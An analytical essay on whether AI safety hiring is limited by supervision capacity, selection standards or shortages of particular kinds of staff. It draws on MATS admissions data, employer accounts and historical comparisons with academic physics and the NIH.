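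Funders may have caused part of the shortage. In 2022 an influential memo argued that bringing many people into AI safety quickly would lower the field's quality. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that grantmakers held back the growth of young organisations, while AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year without worrying about dilution. If learning to supervise takes about three years, people who might have joined in 2022 would be supervisors by now.

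*There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that new organisations could absorb some of the people existing ones can't, though its author had recently started one and admits to being biased. A new organisation adds supervision capacity if its founder wasn't already supervising people elsewhere, as may be true of some of the mentors MATS turned away. If the founder leaves a job managing a team, the old employer loses roughly as much capacity as the new one gains.

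An employer that says it has no capacity may also mean that it would rather not train anyone. Training takes senior staff's time now, and the benefit comes years later, perhaps to another employer. A nonprofit could spend three years teaching a researcher and then lose them to an AI company that pays twice as much. Each employer therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, although the field would have more supervisors if they all did some of it.

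Even programmes that exist to train people prefer those who need little training. yams and colleagues wrote that it was more reliable for MATS to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to teach a fast learner from scratch. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS picks the people it can move most quickly into leading research or building up the field, rather than those it would improve the most. He argued that this helps everyone in the end, because such people go on to mentor others. The 2024 interviews partly support him, since they suggest that learning to do useful research usually takes years, and MATS then lasted ten weeks. But someone still has to provide those years of training for talented beginners with no experience.

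Poor recruitment can also hold hiring back. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that the people doing the hiring often had no background in recruitment and no clear description of a good candidate. The commenter said these recruiters avoided risk and favoured applicants they already knew. They may then reject other applicants even when supervisors have time for them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an employer lacks the capacity to train beginners or is reluctant to do it. An employer that is short of supervisors should be willing to spend money on fixing that, as Anthropic's interpretability team was when it advertised for managers in 2024. One that has had funding for a year but hasn't looked for a manager or freed any senior staff to supervise probably doesn't want beginners very much. Funders could find out by offering to pay for both a beginner's salary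 and the senior staff time the beginner takes up, and seeing how many employers accept.

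## Are people chosen by rank or by meeting a standard?

A mentor with one free place has to rank the applicants if several are good enough, but can leave the place empty if none are. Rejected applicants can't tell whether they fell below the standard or met it and were ranked lower than someone else.

The most detailed evidence comes from an unsigned analysis of admissions data by MATS (2026), which covers five rounds of applications up to summer 2026.

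### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS planned to take 120 fellows that summer. Applicants first described their background and motivation and said which research areas interested them. An AI model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. In empirical research, which about three-quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the grades into a score out of 4:

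score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplies the research grade by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in an area close to the mentors' own, and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. An applicant with grades of 3 for research, 2.9 for technical skills and 3 for soft skills would score 2.97 overall with directly relevant experience, but 2.37 with distant experience. The average among applicants who reached the mentors was 2.46, so relevance alone could move this applicant from well above average to below it.

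The highest scorers, and some people MATS let through for other reasons, could then apply to particular mentors. The mentors read the applications, tested or interviewed the applicants they liked, and gave MATS a ranked list. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the numbers.

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the minimum standard | 1,991 | 90.4% |
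| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Went further with a mentor, usually to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Went on the waitlist | 63 | 2.9% |

Only 212 people failed the minimum standard. MATS cut another 1,187 at the scoring step to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. Those people were competing with other applicants, because some would have gone through if the others had been weaker. Many might still have been rejected later, since mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers they saw.

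### What the waitlist shows

The 126 offers roughly match the 120 places. The 63 people on the waitlist had each impressed at least one mentor enough to appear on a list, but they missed out because other applicants ranked higher. MATS would probably have admitted many of them if it had had more room.

MATS limits its places even when mentors want more fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Even an unusually good group of applicants could not have filled the other 143 requests, although MATS does plan larger rounds for later.

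The 330 people whom mentors examined more closely but didn't rank are harder to interpret. A mentor who interviews five people and lists two may have thought the other three weren't good enough. But a mentor with only one place has little reason to list five names, so some of the 330 may have been good enough too. The 519 also include some people whom mentors reviewed without a test or interview.

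Separating the two explanations requires knowing how many places each mentor had and how many they filled. A mentor with three places who listed one person was applying a standard, while one who listed nine had to choose among people they would have accepted. The published tables don't include these numbers. MATS could also ask mentors which interviewees they would have taken if places were unlimited.

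Mentors didn't all judge applicants by the same standard. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with the rankings of 25 mentors or mentoring groups, each of which ranked at least five people. The correlation ranged from +0.88, where the two orders nearly matched, to −0.60, where the mentor tended to prefer people with lower scores. Most of the lists had 13 names or fewer, so the figure for any one mentor is unreliable. Still, an applicant's chances probably depend a good deal on which mentors they apply to, and a strong new applicant mainly lowers the chances of others who want the same mentor.

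### Acceptance rates since 2022

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The offer rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, but it's unclear whether these percentages cover the same people, so the increase may not mean that MATS has become slightly easier to get into.

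The 4.3% is a share of everyone who did the first stage of the 2025 application. Kidd put the rate at about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that round, and the round's 98 fellows are 6.7% of that total, which is consistent with Kidd's figure. It also lists 2,210 for summer 2026, including a few duplicates. If "completed" means the same in both years, MATS became harder to get into.

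The 2026 MATS offer rate probably isn't comparable with the earlier rates. The 2026 total includes people who failed the first screen, and 412 applicants who gave no references, although MATS asks for references only at the next step. Without those 412, the offer rate is 7%, about the same as in 2025. The 2026 rate also counts offers, while the earlier ones may count people who joined. There is no good evidence that the rate rose or fell between the two summers.

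The fall in MATS's acceptance rate since 2022 is much too large to be explained by differences in definitions. If the 31 fellows of summer 2022 were a third of the applicants, about a hundred people applied. By summer 2026 MATS had roughly four times as many places and more than twenty times as many applicants.

### Fellowships with empty places

Unfilled places are better evidence of a standard than a large number of rejections. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek estimates that there are 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance work. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. She suggests these programs may have had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. She reports the same of many research fellowships, some of which accept less than 3% of applicants.

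If she is right, an additional good applicant could have joined one of these programmes without displacing anyone. But the claim relies on data that Zurek had not yet published, and she doesn't name the programmes or say how many places stayed empty. Some places may have been empty because people withdrew late, or because applicants wanted mentors who had no places left. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes the opposite problem, far more applicants than organisations can accept. A programme can have both problems if few of its many applicants are good enough, but MATS clearly had more people its mentors would consider than it had places.

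Employers also describe a standard they want candidates to meet. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI, and had trouble finding them. Such accounts are weaker evidence of hiring by a standard than a job left unfilled.

### Who wrote the MATS analysis?

The analysis of MATS admissions uses anonymised copies of internal records and makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 round, so its writer almost certainly worked for or with MATS. The analysis is not on MATS's own website.

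The notes call the sorting of referees into categories a "Sanyu-side" step. Rajakumar runs the application process, according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*. He may have been involved, but people don't usually describe their own work that way, so the writer could be a colleague. The notes also mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give standing instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Most likely, someone at MATS produced the analysis with a lot of help from AI, which may have written much of the text.

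The text sometimes contradicts the tables. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that applicants in the top tenth by score have a 60–70% chance of a place on a mentor's list, but its table shows that mentors ranked only 28.7% of the top fifth. Even if all the ranked applicants were in the top tenth, the chance would be about 57%. The tables seem more trustworthy than the comments on them, though nobody outside MATS can check either against the original records.

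### How well do applications predict performance?

After a round ends, mentors rate their fellows on research execution, technical skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses a regression to predict the average of these ratings from the fellows' applications. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the regression accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

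According to the text, applications explain less than 25% of the variation, but the R² is higher than that in two of the three rounds. The R² values are probably too high, because a regression with many predictors and few people will fit some patterns that are due to luck. With k useless predictors and n people, the expected R² is k / (n − 1). The last column of the table assumes five predictors in the earliest round and nine in the others, as the description of the data suggests.

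| Round | Fellows | R² | R² expected from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.077 | 0.09 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.339 | 0.14 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.264 | 0.17 |

The result for winter 2024–25 is no better than chance. The other two are better, but not by as much as they first appear.

Even if the true R² were 0.25, which is a correlation of 0.5, the scores would often rank people in the wrong order. If scores and ratings follow normal curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen fellows would get the better rating about two times in three. For two people with nearly equal scores, the chance would be close to one in two. Many of the 63 people on the waitlist may therefore have been as good as those who got offers.

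The coding test is an even clearer case. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that people with higher scores were noticeably more likely to be admitted in each of the same three rounds. Among those admitted, however, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The paper concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

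That conclusion may be too strong, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, uses simulations of university admissions to explain this problem. If performance depends on several qualities, people with low test scores get in only if they are strong in other ways. They then do well, which makes the test look useless.

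Suppose applicants are graded from 1 to 5 on coding and on research judgement, every combination is equally common, and performance is the sum of the two grades. Among all applicants, coding accounts for half of the variation in performance. If a programme admits only those with a total of at least 8, coding accounts for a quarter of the variation among them. If it admitted only people with a total of exactly 8, coding would not predict performance at all, because anyone with 3 for coding would have 5 for judgement.

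The MATS results show that the programme has little basis for fine distinctions among the people near the top, who are the ones it has to rank. They don't show that coding ability is irrelevant, or that the programme can't use applications to separate strong applicants from hopeless ones. The mentors' ratings are also imperfect, because someone who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, and the mentors chose these fellows themselves.

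### Why people who reapply do better

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied in an earlier round, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who reapply are not a random sample of rejected applicants, so this difference doesn't show that trying again would more than double a rejected applicant's chances.

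Suppose 1,000 people apply for the first time. Of the 1,000, 200 are strong applicants with a 20% chance each, and the other 800 have a 2.5% chance each, so 60 people succeed, or 6%. If half of the unsuccessful strong applicants reapply but only a tenth of the others do, the returning group has 80 strong applicants and 78 weaker ones. Even though nobody has improved, about 18 of these 158 people will succeed, or 11%.

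Some people probably improve between applications, or at least learn to write a better one. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors' review, returning and first-time applicants had nearly the same average score (2.51 and 2.44), but mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers. Mentors may have noticed progress that wasn't reflected in the score, or already known some of these people. MATS recorded only whether someone had applied before, not when or how close they had come to getting in. Following the same people from one round to the next would show how much each explanation matters.

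### Has the quality of MATS fellows risen?

If MATS ranks a rapidly growing pool of applicants, we might expect each round of fellows to be better than the last. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its standards in every programme for four years. He said mentors' ratings, coding scores and fellows' later jobs had all consistently improved.

A critic replied that the typical fellow had obviously become worse over the last few rounds. The critic claimed that half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, even by the end of a programme. The critic thought recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones but contributed less to the field. Kidd denied the claim about half the fellows and thought the critic was noticing a shift from theoretical research to experiments.

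The critic also objected to using the low acceptance rate as evidence. A more attractive programme draws more people who want the prestige or a well-paid job and have learned what an application should look like. Rejecting more of them doesn't prove that those who get through are better.

A fellow who attended both an early round and the summer 2025 one guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The early round had more people who greatly impressed this fellow, but also more who were very incompetent. In the later round, some fellows seemed never to have thought much about the risk of human extinction, although most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested that the change happened because the limited number of people who had been interested in AI safety for years had applied to the first rounds.

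MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The first three show no consistent rise, and the fourth didn't exist when Kidd made his claim in 2025. Ratings may have risen before 2024, and the increase in winter 2026 could be real, although that cohort's score had to be calculated differently.

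Mentors probably also expect more as fellows get better, so steady ratings could hide an improvement. The coding scores don't settle the matter, since they haven't predicted mentors' ratings. In summer 2025, fellows with better coding scores even tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals, with a correlation of −0.33 for each. This might support the critic's view that MATS selects for the wrong things, but Small's argument also applies here, since people with weaker coding may have got in because they knew a lot about AI safety.

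Kidd and the critic mostly disagree about what a good fellow is. Kidd accepted that more mentors now look mainly for the ability to carry out research, and he thinks this is good. Fellows have quite possibly become better at experiments and, on average, less interested in why the experiments matter.

### Why employers trust a mentor they know

Employers can tell little from applications about who will do well, so they look for a reference from someone who has seen the candidate work. In its late 2025 interviews with employers, MATS found that such references counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. The best came from researchers whom the employer already trusted and who had supervised enough people to compare them. Ordinary academic letters were of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

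Applicants to MATS also benefit from such contacts. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Some of this gap must come from the applicants themselves, because people who have worked at such an organisation tend to have more relevant experience.

The referee's employer is less useful for predicting how a fellow will perform. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at the winter 2026 round, in which fellows with an AI safety referee had an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. Once the regression included central reviewers' scores, adding whether a fellow had an AI safety referee didn't improve the prediction. The sample was small, and the analysis considered only where the referee worked. A detailed opinion from someone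 who had watched the applicant for three months could be much more informative.

Neel Nanda's trainees provide a small test of this. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of them who also went through the central process for summer 2026. Five of the nine who passed the scoring step ended up on a mentor's list, as did eight of the 14 who failed it, so the two groups did about equally well. None of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed made a list. Nanda runs his own selection and probably ranked several of these trainees himself, having seen their work. The result shows how much seeing someone's work can affect the decision, but not yet whether choosing people this way led to better research.

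### Prestige in faculty hiring

Academic hiring relies heavily on where a candidate trained. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers tenure-track faculty at all PhD-granting US universities from 2011 to 2020, and finds stark inequalities in how many professors each university had trained. *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports that a few universities trained one in eight of the country's tenure-track faculty. In history, 39% of faculty came from the top five programmes, and in political science 34%.

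The same universities still rank highest later in professors' careers. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) ranks 354 universities by their success in placing and hiring new faculty, then again by professors' later moves between universities. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.75.

Personal connections also seem to matter. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) shows that knowing who a new professor has written papers with improves predictions of where they will be hired. The improvement is largest at the very top, where candidates have similar publications and come from similar departments. Well-connected co-authors could be doing candidates favours, but they may also choose to work with the best students.

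A high cutoff can turn a modest difference between groups into a large gap in results, so a large gap doesn't prove that hiring committees are unfair. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) show this in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*. They scored 1,871 psychology graduate students by adding up the impact factors of the journals they had published in. A journal's impact factor measures how often its papers are cited. Students at top-ten universities averaged 11.7 points and the others 5.7. The two groups overlapped so much that anyone guessing a student's group from the score would have been right only 56% of the time.

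The model assumes that universities hire everyone above a cutoff c. If scores in a group follow an exponential curve with average m, the share above the cutoff is

e^(−c/m).

About 5% of graduates got faculty jobs, which put the cutoff at 22.2 points. At that cutoff, the formula gives faculty jobs to about 15% of graduates from the top-ten universities and 2% of graduates from the rest, a ratio of nearly eight to one. With a cutoff of 5 points, the shares would be 65% and 41%. The ratio grows with the cutoff because very high scores are much rarer in the group with the lower average.

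The eightfold gap is a model's prediction rather than a count of who found jobs, and it depends on the assumed curve. When Miuccio and colleagues left out students with no publications and dropped the assumption about the curve, the shares were 8.2% and 3.3%, a ratio of about 2.5. Publications are also an imperfect measure of merit, since being in a famous laboratory can make it easier to publish in a famous journal. The general point still holds, and it applies more strongly when hiring is more selective.

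### Could AI safety develop a similar hierarchy?

The same arithmetic applies to fellowships. If MATS alumni are slightly stronger on average than other applicants, an employer that hires only the top 2% will hire a disproportionate number of them, even if it ignores the fellowship itself. Their large share of the field therefore doesn't show that employers favour them. *Where do AI safety fellows go* leaves open which fellowships lead to jobs at which AI companies. Even with that data, testing for favouritism would require an independent measure of how good the fellows were.

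References could make a small advantage last. A fellow who impresses a known mentor gets a good job, and a few years later may be a mentor whose own recommendations count. In summer 2026, MATS's mentors included groups at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so some employers could watch possible recruits for three months before deciding whether to hire them. That is probably a better way to judge people than reading their publications. But an equally good researcher who hasn't worked with a trusted mentor can't get such a reference, and MATS chooses who gets that chance partly from applications that don't predict performance very well.

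For now, newcomers to AI safety have more ways around this than a historian with a PhD from an obscure university. They can apply for another fellowship within months, and they can show their work directly. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of organisations in the field strongly encouraged applicants to publish projects, essays and tools as evidence that they can do the work.

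MATS's interviews produced two proposals for giving employers better evidence about candidates. One is a standard evaluation form in which mentors would describe a fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare but wouldn't help people without a mentor. The other is a work trial of about four weeks, which would let employers assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. It could help outsiders a great deal if employers don't fill the trials with people their colleagues have recommended.

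## Is the surplus the same for every kind of role?

MATS had more good applicants than places in summer 2026, but it mainly trains researchers. Employers who need someone to run a programme, secure a computer network or give out grants often say they can't fill the job, even with plenty of applications.

### Hundreds of applications and nobody to hire

In April 2026 Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. Its organisers wrote that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract only zero to five, even when hundreds of people apply. By "qualified" they meant generally competent, strongly committed to the field's aims and reasonably familiar with AI safety.

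These figures are the organisers' impressions, based on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people. The organisers published no count of openings or applicants, and they were launching a programme to fill the gap they described.

The organisers counted about 300 non-research fellowship places a year and more than 2,000 for research. They also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in the field and a few thousand do research. If those numbers are 300 and 3,000, non-research work has slightly more training places per existing job than research does, so the difference in places is weak evidence of a shortage. Better evidence is the organisers' estimate that existing programmes led to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year. Fieldbuilding means helping the field grow, for example by running fellowships, recruiting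 people or advising donors.

Other employers' accounts are mixed. The post that drew 670 applications (see the first section) was for special projects, a generalist's job. In the same interviews, one leader was very impressed by the applicants' experience in operations. The head of a small research organisation said that operations hiring wasn't among its main problems, because it had recently filled the job through a referral. Employers with the right contacts may not notice a shortage that is obvious to others.

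Seniority explains some of the mismatch. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs of all kinds that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Of these, 46% had a senior title and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so the share of all jobs open to beginners may be even lower.

### Operations and programme management

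Organisations can usually hire accountants, lawyers and human resources specialists from outside AI safety, because those skills are much the same everywhere. Programme managers and recruiters are harder to find. Someone who selects fellows, for instance, needs to know which skills the field's employers will want in a year or two. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, almost every operations job at a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, but many at larger organisations don't.

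Senior operations staff, such as a head of operations or a chief of staff, seem to be the scarcest. Employers want both experience and commitment to the cause, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the organisation's aims. A vacancy in one of these roles can also block other hiring, because somebody has to set up contracts, payroll and recruitment for new researchers.

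### Security and policy

AI companies need people who can protect their models and data from theft. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the AI companies' openings required information security skills. Regulators need security specialists too, but very few programmes train them for AI safety. It's unclear how long the demand will last, because AI models have become very good at finding security flaws.

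Policy employers often need someone who meets several unrelated requirements. Work on US policy usually means living in or near Washington, and work on EU policy means Brussels. Some government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance, and some require a degree in law or public policy. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot also wanted policy leads who had worked directly with government and already knew people there.

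Suppose 400 people apply for a policy job in Washington. Half are US citizens, and half of those can live there, which leaves 100. If a fifth of the 100 have worked in government and a quarter of those understand AI, five remain. No single requirement is very strict, but together they exclude almost 99% of the applicants.

The supply of policy people is harder to judge than the supply of researchers. The fullest public account of what these employers want dates from 2023, before much of the field's recent growth.

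### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90.

One more grantmaker can greatly increase how much money reaches the field. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He also said that the foundation routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Yet according to a rejection email that a reader later posted, these roles drew over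 1,500 applications.

Another reader asked why the foundation didn't offer the job to the runner-up. The reply was that it sometimes did, but never hired anyone below its bar. If hiring rounds this large still end with empty posts, grantmaking clearly has a hiring bar.

The bar depends less on age than one might expect. Muehlhauser had hired several people straight from university or graduate school, and they were moving large sums within 18 months. But each needed an experienced manager, so the amount of supervision available limits hiring here too. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, adds that funders are very careful about whom they trust with millions of dollars. A manager can read a researcher's paper before it goes out, but can't easily check a grant decision without repeating much of the investigation.

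The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He named five organisations he thought could make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation could spend more money usefully and still fall short of the return Coefficient Giving wanted. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time planning new organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

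The grantmaker shortage is therefore partly a choice by foundations. A foundation that accepted quicker, less careful decisions could give away the same money with fewer people, though it would probably fund more bad projects.

### Why researchers don't compete for management jobs

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that AI safety is unusual in rewarding researchers more than other staff, including the people who lead organisations. In most organisations, people compete to become the boss because the boss has more money, status and power. Zurek also notes that technical jobs tend to pay better than fieldbuilding ones.

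Researchers also get credit more easily. A researcher can point to a published paper, while a grantmaker's best decisions are usually confidential and a good operations manager mostly prevents problems that nobody else hears about. If people choose careers partly for recognition, they will crowd into research and leave management posts open, even when they would be better managers than researchers.

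This could also make a shortage of managers hard to see. When a leader leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take the job out of duty. The organisation then has no vacancy to report, although it has one fewer researcher and perhaps a mediocre manager.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Zurek found no systematic data on how many leaders the field lacks, and no solid evidence that it has too few founders. Selection and training may explain much of the pattern more simply. Most fellowships select people for research ability, and someone who has spent two years learning to do research will naturally look for a research job. Paying managers more than researchers should move some researchers into management fairly quickly if status and pay are the main cause, but it would do less if the cause is training.

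### Surplus and shortage in American science

A decade ago, Americans were arguing about whether the country had too few or too many workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Xue and Larson (2015), in *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, concluded that it had both shortages and surpluses. They compare the labor market to taxi ranks, where the passengers are workers and the taxis are jobs. Taxis may be waiting for passengers at the airport while passengers wait for taxis outside a hotel across town. Each combination of discipline, degree and location has its own rank, so the total number of taxis in the city is a poor guide to how long anyone will wait.

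They found no academic discipline with a shortage. In 2010, fewer than 15% of new PhDs in science, engineering and health had a tenure-track post within three years. In industry, whether there was a shortage depended on the occupation. Unemployment among software developers fell from 4% in 2011 to 2.2% in early 2013. Among chemists, it reached 4.6% in 2012, the highest in 40 years, after drug companies cut hundreds of thousands of jobs.

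Government had shortages in a few specialities, often because of rules about who could do the work. One recruiter for engineering startups received dozens of applications from qualified foreigners with doctorates in materials science, but couldn't hire them because the government funding was only for US citizens. Government employers also struggled to find electrical engineers with doctorates. Private employers didn't mention this problem, and unemployment among electrical engineers jumped to 6.5% in early 2013. Xue and Larson concluded that the citizenship rule was the probable cause of the government shortage.

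Their own evidence from employers is limited to interviews with only 18 recruiters, which they used to fill gaps in published research. But the electrical engineers are a useful comparison for AI safety because they show how a single requirement can create a shortage in an occupation where many people are looking for work. A defence contractor can't waive the citizenship rule, but an AI safety organisation that asks for inside knowledge of the field could ask for less of it.

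### Do these jobs need insiders?

Many experienced outsiders think employers have created the generalist shortage. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's six months of trying to enter the field. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses, went to events and treated paying clients as a side project. By June, this had produced some promising leads but no paid contract. A reader commented that if employers were desperate for generalists, nobody would have to work for free for months to get a job, and that employers should at least say they want highly skilled ones.

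A hiring manager replied that this is hard to put in an advertisement. "Senior" discourages talented young people, and "highly skilled" mainly tests how confident the reader is. Asking trusted contacts for names works better, but then the employer never hires anyone outside that circle.

Employers may also mistake familiarity with the field for commitment to it. In interviews from 2026, five people on the hiring side described questions about a candidate's values that depended on which events the candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the field's vocabulary. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although the specialist had spent much of that career making quick decisions with poor information.

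Zurek claimed that there are almost no experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A reader raised a similar objection to this, pointing to the environmental movement, especially the Sierra Club, which has been organising people for about 130 years and has chapters in every US state. Zurek accepted that people with such experience exist, but said they were hard to find because they have no common job title or professional community.

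The two sides disagree most about how long an outsider needs to learn the field. BlueDot reports that employers don't require years of AI safety experience, and recommends its own free 30-hour course for the necessary background. Several senior staff in the 2026 interviews thought that a capable professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and considered the hire a great success.

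Others doubt that weeks are enough. One fieldbuilder replied that this would take far more personal mentoring than anyone is likely to give. He argued that people in AI safety disagree deeply about strategy, and that a newcomer who has read a short summary of their views may wrongly think they understand those views. Zurek had organised a local community in effective altruism, a movement closely connected with AI safety, and still needed six months on the Astra fellowship's fieldbuilding track to make the change.

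For some management jobs, the obstacle for candidates is a lack of technical knowledge. One experienced hiring manager compared two hypothetical candidates, a MATS graduate who had become a research manager and a tech company manager with a business degree. The hiring manager had taught researchers to manage people before, but didn't expect to be able to teach the tech company manager enough to set research priorities, and so preferred the MATS graduate.

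All of this is anecdotal, but separating the jobs reduces the disagreement. An experienced operations manager can probably learn what a small organisation does within a few months. A grantmaker has to judge whether a proposal is new, whether its author is any good and who has already tried something similar, which takes much longer to learn. Employers who demand the same inside knowledge for both jobs are likely to leave some operations jobs empty unnecessarily.

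If employers are right about what the jobs require, few applicants meet the hiring bar for most generalist posts. In that case, anyone who acquires the missing knowledge can fill an empty post without displacing another candidate. The few posts for beginners may be an exception, because many people want them.

If the critics are right, these jobs still aren't a tournament, because employers leave them empty instead of hiring the best applicant available. They could become one if employers took outside experience seriously. Suppose this raised the number of qualified applicants for a post from two to 30. The employer would have to rank them and turn 29 away. The outsiders would have a chance they don't have now, and the organisation would probably get someone better, but the two insiders would face much stiffer competition.

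## Could AI safety hiring become more like academia?

American physics once had a shortage of qualified people like the one many AI safety employers describe now. Throughout the 1950s and into the mid-1960s, more employers than job-seekers signed up with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. By 1968 there were nearly four young physicists for each advertised job. In 1971 there were 1,053 people for 53 jobs, or about 20 for each.

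*Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) takes these numbers from the institute's archives. They cover only the people and employers who used one service, so they probably exaggerate how hard it was to find any job in physics. But they show that a field can go from a shortage of people to a shortage of jobs in about five years. The same could happen to AI safety if its growth slowed suddenly, or if AI took over the work beginners do.

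### Physics before and after 1970

After the Second World War, physics training grew even faster than the AI safety workforce has recently. The number of new physics PhDs grew about 50% a year between 1945 and 1951, doubling every 1.7 years. Returning veterans accounted for part of this growth, but the expansion continued long after they had graduated. The number of American institutions awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

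The physicist Goodstein (1994) describes the longer trend in *The Big Crunch*. American universities produced about 10 physics PhDs a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. If that growth of roughly 7% a year had continued, they would have produced about 5,000 a year by the mid-1990s. Universities and company and government laboratories were all expanding in the 1950s and 1960s, so new graduates could choose among excellent jobs.

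According to Kaiser, military money had supported nearly all physics graduate students since the war. In the late 1960s the Defense Department began to doubt that it was getting enough in return. The government also stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and in the early 1970s it cut spending on defence and education. The number of new physics PhDs peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while the number across all fields fell by 8%.

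University research jobs became a tournament after 1970 even though their number kept growing. Goodstein notes that inflation-adjusted federal research funding and the number of academic researchers both doubled over the next 24 years or so. But that is only about 3% a year, and he estimates that a professor at a research university trained about 15 PhDs in a career. If careers last 30 years, the formula from the third section gives one opening for every eight graduates.

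### When the NIH budget stopped growing

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went through a faster version of this. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, about 12% a year after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The government then froze it. By 2007, inflation had left it worth 6.6% less than in 2004, according to Freeman and Van Reenen's *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008).

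Laboratories had used the new money to hire graduate students and postdocs, who then looked for independent positions as the money stopped growing. From 2003 to 2006, the NIH reduced the number of new grants by 20%. Researchers sent in more proposals, because a laboratory without a grant might have to close. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each grant they won.

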